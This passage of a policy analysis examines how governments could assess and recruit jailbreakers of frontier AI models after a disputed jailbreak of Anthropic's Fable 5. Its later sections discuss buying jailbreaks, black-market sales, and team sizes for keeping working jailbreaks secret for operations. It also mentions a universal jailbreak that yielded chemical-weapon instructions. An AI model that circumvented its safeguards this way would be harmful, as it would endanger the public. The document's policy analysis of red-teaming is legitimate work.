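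Anthropic ran that comparison and published the result on June 30. The government could also have run it, because the other models were publicly available and Amazon's report contained only a few vulnerabilities. A competent team could perhaps have finished in a day. There is no public sign that the government ran the comparison before Lutnick sent his letter.

CAISI was the obvious agency to ask, since it tests models and belongs to the department that issued the order. Cai and Haslett name no one from CAISI among the officials on the calls with Amodei. Its researchers did test Fable's old and new safeguards, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that they reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

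Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both versions of the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order. But a general verdict on the safeguards doesn't show how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

The government's main weakness in June was therefore probably organisation rather than skill. It had testers at CAISI and hackers at the National Security Agency, but no agreed procedure for getting a technical answer from them before the White House acted.

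### CNAS's plan for the next report

CNAS proposed such a procedure on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. CAISI and the National Security Agency would meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The two agencies would also run a permanent office or process for handling reported jailbreaks. For each report, they would:

1. reproduce the attack and try variations of it;
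2. test it on other companies' models;
3. grade its severity;
4. share the result across the government;
5. decide what the public can safely learn.

Officials would then choose a response that fitted the grade.

In the Fable case, the first step would have shown whether Amazon had found an isolated gap or one of many, which was the administration's real worry. The second step would have tested Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same things. Officials might still have restricted the model because of their concerns about Mythos, but they would have had to defend the order on those grounds.

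The proposal sets no deadline, and a White House that wants an answer within hours may not wait for a careful test. It also doesn't say what should happen to a model while the agencies investigate. A short, automatic pause would protect the public from a serious jailbreak, but it would let anyone with a plausible report interrupt a competitor's business.

Better testing also wouldn't settle whether the government has the legal power to act. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that don't suit publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

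Most of the known steps since June have come from industry. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to give government testers early access, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it builds in response and set aside computing power for government research. The draft severity scales from Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum could give industry and government common terms for describing how serious a jailbreak is.

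The June executive order also provides for a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic has promised to join. The clearinghouse could help officials deal with flaws a jailbroken model discovers, but it won't necessarily test the jailbreak itself. The government doesn't appear to have announced an intake process like the one CNAS proposed. Anthropic has committed to first investigate a reported jailbreak, then notify the government if it considers the jailbreak significant. In June, Anthropic and the White House disagreed about whether a jailbreak was significant.

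## How a government could recruit outside jailbreakers, and what stands in the way

A few skilled jailbreakers could probably have settled much of the Fable 5 dispute within days if the White House had asked them to. A government that needs more of these people can hire them, borrow them, pay a testing firm, run a contest, or buy jailbreaks they have already found.

### Jobs at AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best evidence that a government can hire people who break frontier models. According to a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express, it has roughly 100 staff, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding over an unstated period. Only a few of them attack safeguards. AISI's job advert *Control Red Team* describes the whole red team as "about a dozen people".

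Those people are cheap by government standards. *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert from the AI Security Institute (AISI) that closed on September 30, 2026, lists most offers at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, plus a pension contribution of 28.97 percent of the base part of the salary. With pensions, twelve people would cost about £0.9 million a year at the bottom of that range and £2 million at the top, excluding computing power and support staff. Many AISI employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Indian Express, and some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty".

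In return, the institute offers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, the chance to publish, and influence at the top of government. In its advert, it asks for published machine-learning research and well-written code, and lists red-teaming experience as an extra. A self-taught contest winner with no papers might not seem an obvious candidate, although the institute describes its criteria as only examples.

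Hiring is slow and probably takes a few months. The advert gives no timetable, but it lists six stages, from a first assessment to an interview with senior leaders, and candidates must also pass security checks. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that outside evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its release and now get as little as five days (Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*). A government therefore has to hire its testers before it knows which model they will need to test. But employment gives it more control over secrecy than any other channel, because it has vetted the staff and can discipline anyone who leaks.

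### Why CAISI has found it harder

CAISI, the American agency, pays about as well as AISI. IFP, a Washington think tank, assumes a salary of $195,200 for a typical technical employee at CAISI, and AISI's £145,000 is worth about $195,000. The two agencies differ in how many people they can afford. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so a dozen testers would cost $4.2 million, or 42 percent of the $10 million Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026.

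CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, probably because it also counts a loan that brings CAISI's total to about $15 million. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is $80 million to $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer.

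Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out. Its staff are well regarded and include Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, so CAISI seems to lack people and money more than talent.

CAISI may get more money. The president's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $27 million for the agency, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. At a July hearing, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said expert testers are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

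The agency has also been an unstable place to work, which a bigger budget wouldn't fix. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026)). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now acting director. By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according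 to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The people who know most about AI companies' safeguards have often worked for one of those companies. If a past job at an out-of-favour company can end an appointment in four days, as in the Burns case, some of the best candidates won't apply.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. Outside jailbreakers often work for public credit, which CAISI, unlike AISI, mostly can't offer now.

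### Borrowing people and hiring firms

A government can also borrow an expert from another employer. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 call for outside experts, offers guest researcher posts and collaborations with nonprofits as well as federal jobs. The listed work includes testing how easily models can be jailbroken. US agencies can also take people on temporary assignment from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. An academic could spend a year in government and then return to the same job, which is easier to ask of someone than a career change. IFP considers temporary staff a stopgap that wouldn't be enough for even a minimal CAISI.

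According to an unofficial summary, Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill before Congress would extend through 2035 the power of CAISI's parent institute to hire critical technical experts, and would set security rules for temporary fellows from outside government.

Paying a specialist firm is faster. FAR.AI already tests released models for governments, including the European Union's AI Office, according to AI Frontiers. The price isn't public. At IFP's full cost per employee, three specialists working for three weeks would cost about $61,000 before the firm's profit, so a single test probably costs tens of thousands of dollars or somewhat more. A firm already under contract could start within days, but negotiating a new contract for each model could easily take longer than the test.

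Firms are less suited to a government that wants to keep jailbreaks for its own use. FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for developers, including OpenAI. A firm that secretly gave a spy agency working jailbreaks for its other clients' models would risk losing those clients and the early access to models that makes it good at this work. An agency could hire a contractor with no such clients, but it would probably get less experienced people.

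### Contests run by governments

In 2016 the US Defense Department ran Hack the Pentagon, which paid outsiders to find flaws in several of its public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, and in less than a month they found 138 valid flaws. The programme cost about $150,000, around half of it in prizes, and Defense Secretary Ash Carter estimated that an ordinary security audit would have cost more than $1 million. Participants had to accept background checks, even though the websites were public.

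The closest precedent for AI models took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. With White House support, about 2,200 people took turns attacking models from eight companies. The event showed that companies will let a crowd attack their products when a government backs the idea. But it was a poor test of strong safeguards, because each person had only 50 minutes at a laptop and specialists need hours or weeks to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's later contest with Gray Swan ran for about a month, which gave people time to improve.

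A government jailbreaking contest needs the developer's agreement unless it uses open-weight models. The Pentagon could invite hackers to attack its own websites, but it can't give the same permission for a commercial model. A contest's findings are also hard to keep secret, because hundreds of people know what they tried and the developers will expect to see the results.

A jailbreaking competition may help recruitment mainly by showing a government who can break the strongest model. The government can then offer those few people a job or a contract. The organisers should reserve a hard target for this purpose.

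### Buying a jailbreak

Governments have long bought undisclosed software flaws. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside supplier, reportedly around $1 million, for a way into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. In 2019 the broker Zerodium publicly offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything.

No public record shows a government buying a jailbreak, though a private sale would leave little trace. Open Measures found people selling jailbreaks on Telegram, and AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic has warned that researchers without a well-paid legitimate channel may be tempted by a black market. That warning is weak evidence that governments are among the buyers.

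Several things suggest that jailbreaks would sell for much less than phone flaws. An AI company can block a jailbreak for all its users at once, while a phone flaw keeps working on every device whose owner hasn't installed the update. The buyer can't try a jailbreak on the public model without sending it through the developer's servers. The seller can also sell the same text to someone else, and the developer is more likely to discover it with each extra user.

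The alternatives also limit the price. Unless it is in a hurry, a buyer has little reason to pay far more than a specialist team would charge to find a new jailbreak. A seller has little reason to accept less than a company's bounty, and Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks has been as high as $35,000. If a $100,000 jailbreak had a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of being discovered each week, it would last ten weeks on average and cost about $10,000 a week. A hacking unit might pay that for one important operation, but keeping one working jailbreak available all year would cost over $500,000. That is more than IFP's figure for the full cost of employing a specialist.

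### The channels compared

The costs and speeds below are rough estimates except for AISI's payroll and Hack the Pentagon's budget.

| Channel | Example | Cost | Speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | AISI's red team | £0.9 million to £2 million a year for twelve people | months to hire, then immediate | high |
| Borrowed staff | CAISI's guest researchers | up to a full salary each | weeks or months | fairly high, until they go home |
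| Testing firm | FAR.AI for the EU's AI Office | tens of thousands of dollars per test, perhaps more | days with a contract in place | moderate |
| Contest | Hack the Pentagon | $150,000 | months to prepare, weeks to run | low |
| Purchase | no public case for jailbreaks | unknown | immediate if a seller has one | depends on the seller |

### Terms of use, the law and safe harbour

Jailbreaking a commercial model usually breaks the company's terms of use. Whether it also breaks computer-crime law in the United States is uncertain. The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without permission or exceeding the permission given. The Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding permission in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. The department wrote that policy with software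 flaws in mind, so it is less clear whether it covers someone who gets a model to describe a weapon. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing or banning the researcher.

The law is less of a problem for a government than for the outsiders it wants to recruit. The act exempts lawfully authorised work by American intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and government testers who work at a company's invitation have its permission. Independent researchers have neither protection while they are learning to jailbreak models.

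A safe harbour would help with that. An AI Frontiers article points out that existing promises to security researchers may not cover jailbreaking, because companies often exclude it from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all do. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote the article with Adam Gleave, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

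A safe harbour would let researchers practise under their own names without risking their accounts, and a government could see who was skilled. More researchers might also report jailbreaks instead of selling them. The safe harbour wouldn't help a hostile government, because its recruits aren't acting in good faith.

Confidentiality agreements could also stop jailbreakers from sharing their findings with a government. Participants in Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed, and the agreement for OpenAI's bounty covers all prompts and findings. Someone who won such a bounty and then joined a government red team might not be allowed to show the winning jailbreak to colleagues. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want exceptions that let participants tell governments and other affected companies. Anthropic's newer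 programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets people publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, but it doesn't pay.

### Security clearance

Clearance is a smaller obstacle to testing than it might seem. Recruits to AISI's misuse team need a criminal record check and the government's baseline clearance. The institute strongly prefers people who could get the next level up, but it can hire people of any nationality, and Xander Davies, one of the team's two leaders, is American. CAISI is mandated to lead "unclassified" evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, so many of its testers may not need access to classified information. Specialists with clearance can judge the dangerous answers after others have found the jailbreak.

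An intelligence agency that wants to use jailbreaks in operations would have to give its jailbreakers full security clearance or keep them away from the operation, because the requests sent to the model would reveal the agency's targets. Full clearance can take many months and rules out most foreigners. It also rules out anyone who won't reveal their real name, and some well-known jailbreakers use pseudonyms. An uncleared jailbreaker could instead develop a method on harmless stand-in tasks and hand it to cleared staff. However, the method may then fail on the real task, and the jailbreaker wouldn't be there to fix it.

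### People who won't work for a military or an administration

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. There seems to be no survey of how many skilled jailbreakers would refuse military work, but some presumably share the Google employees' objections.

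A government can avoid many of these obstacles by choosing the employer and the purpose carefully. AISI asks people to make models safer and tells companies about the flaws it finds so that they can fix them. Someone who would refuse to join a hacking unit might gladly work there, or do the same work at a nonprofit under a government contract. This approach fails if recruits suspect that an intelligence agency will quietly keep some of their findings for itself.

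Objections to a particular administration are harder to deal with, because a testing agency has no control over who is president. A fixed contract of one or two years limits a recruit's commitment. The House bill that raises CAISI's funding would also establish the agency in law, which would protect it somewhat from political changes. Transformer suggests that the added stability might attract more talent.

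### Jailbreaks that expire and skill that is hard to hand over

A jailbreak that a government buys or gets through a contest may stop working within weeks. Someone who can find new ones is more valuable, so a government that needs jailbreaks repeatedly should recruit people and treat individual jailbreaks as samples of their work.

A government would find it hard to keep a jailbreaker's skill after that person leaves. Jailbreakers rely partly on a feel for which approaches are worth pursuing, and a written manual may not teach that. The FBI had a related problem when it bought a tool to break into an iPhone. The bureau said it had not bought the rights to the technical details of how the tool worked, so it had little to pass on to anyone who might have fixed the flaw.

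Jailbreakers can build part of their skill into software. The work described in AISI's advert includes building automated methods of attacking safeguards, which the institute keeps when staff leave. New recruits probably have to learn the rest by working beside experienced ones. A government should therefore hire at least two or three experienced people and have their terms overlap. If it relies on one person, it may have to start again when that person leaves.

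### Whether to report a jailbreak or keep it

A government that recruits jailbreakers to improve safeguards has to tell the company what its recruits find, but one that wants to use a jailbreak has to keep it secret. Secrecy leaves everyone else exposed to anyone who finds the same weakness. The two aims also attract different recruits and require different promises to companies.

The United States already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds or acquires an unknown flaw normally submits it to a board with members from intelligence, military and civilian departments, including the Commerce Department. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying or law enforcement against how widely the product is used and how much harm an attacker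 could do. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason to keep the flaw secret, and the board reviews retained flaws each year.

This process has weaknesses that would matter for jailbreaks too. Its deliberations are mostly secret. Agreements with foreign partners and suppliers can exempt a flaw from review, so an agency could avoid review by buying a tool on restrictive terms. A flaw that an agency keeps secret can also leak. The National Security Agency kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years. Microsoft fixed it in March 2017, and a group that had obtained the agency's tools published them in April. In May, attackers used the flaw in WannaCry, malware that disrupted hospitals in Britain and computers in about 150 countries. Many of those computers still lacked the fix.

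An annual review would be far too slow for jailbreaks, many of which will stop working within the year. But disclosing a jailbreak does more good than disclosing an ordinary software flaw. Once the company has a working fix, it can immediately protect every user of its hosted model, whereas WannaCry spread through computers that nobody had updated. One reported jailbreak may also help the company find similar ones.

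Keeping a jailbreak secret is risky because others are looking for it too. As a hypothetical example, if five other teams each had a 2 percent chance per week of finding it, the chance that at least one had found it after ten weeks would be 64 percent. The government might have learned something useful in that time, but a hostile state or criminal group might have too.

No public record shows officials putting a jailbreak through the equities process. A version for jailbreaks could require the agency to report each one within days, unless a senior official outside the agency approved a short delay for a named operation. The case for reporting is very strong for a domestic company's widely used model, because the government can often ask the company for an unrestricted version instead. The case for keeping a jailbreak secret is stronger for a hostile country's model, because the government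 can't ask for an unrestricted version. Most of the people left exposed may also live abroad, although a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons endangers everyone.

AISI mostly reports its findings, sharing them with companies, key British officials and other governments. It also keeps much of its research private and works with Britain's national security agencies. This doesn't show that those agencies use its jailbreaks, but companies and recruits have to trust that they don't. If a company came to believe that they did, it could withdraw the early access AISI depends on.

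CAISI's silence doesn't mean the government is keeping jailbreaks for use, since an agency can tell a company everything and publish nothing. But outsiders then can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or whether the government reported it promptly. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. A written rule would be more important under CNAS's plan to have CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) handle reported jailbreaks together, because the NSA both defends American networks and spies on foreign ones.

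AI Frontiers proposes an independent clearinghouse that would take reports from anyone, grade them, and tell all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers could publish after a limited repair period, and the companies would pay for a bounty. The proposal is based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws this way since 1988. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same system. The White House has announced Gold Eagle, its own clearinghouse for software flaws, but did not name CAISI among the agencies developing it, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

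Even with an independent clearinghouse, government officials would hold details of jailbreaks that still worked during the repair period. Researchers might reasonably want a promise that no agency would use these jailbreaks before the fix, but the AI Frontiers proposal doesn't include one.

### How many people it would take

No government has published a staffing plan for this work, so the estimates here are inferred from AISI's size, the attack times in earlier tests and assumed workloads.

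Suppose a government wants to test 15 major releases a year, and each takes three specialists two weeks. That is 90 person-weeks of work, or 180 if they test every model again after the company has changed its safeguards. Four people working 45 weeks a year could do all 180. But releases bunch together, and somebody also has to build automated tools, judge how serious the findings are and train new staff. A permanent team of eight to twelve seems about right, which is about the size of AISI's red team. At IFP's full cost, this would be roughly $3 million to $4 million a year.

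Only two or three of them need to be experienced jailbreakers from outside, if they stay for a year or two and teach the others. A government that just wants to check reports like Amazon's could manage with two or three testers on call for a few days at a time, plus someone who can judge the hacking or biology involved. It would still need an advance agreement that lets them start the same day.

Sustained use takes a different kind of team because jailbreaks stop working as companies block them. Suppose an agency wants three working jailbreaks at all times so that it has spares, each lasts ten weeks on average, and two specialists need three weeks to replace one. The agency then needs about two people working full-time to maintain its supply. If companies block jailbreaks faster and the average life falls to two weeks, it needs nine. Failed searches and holidays could double either number.

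A reasonable guess is that a long campaign against today's strong models would need five to ten specialists throughout, plus other staff to manage accounts and do the actual hacking or research. Getting a single valuable answer might take one or two good people a few weeks. Most states could afford either team, but they would have trouble finding that many skilled people willing to keep their work secret and leave dangerous flaws unfixed.
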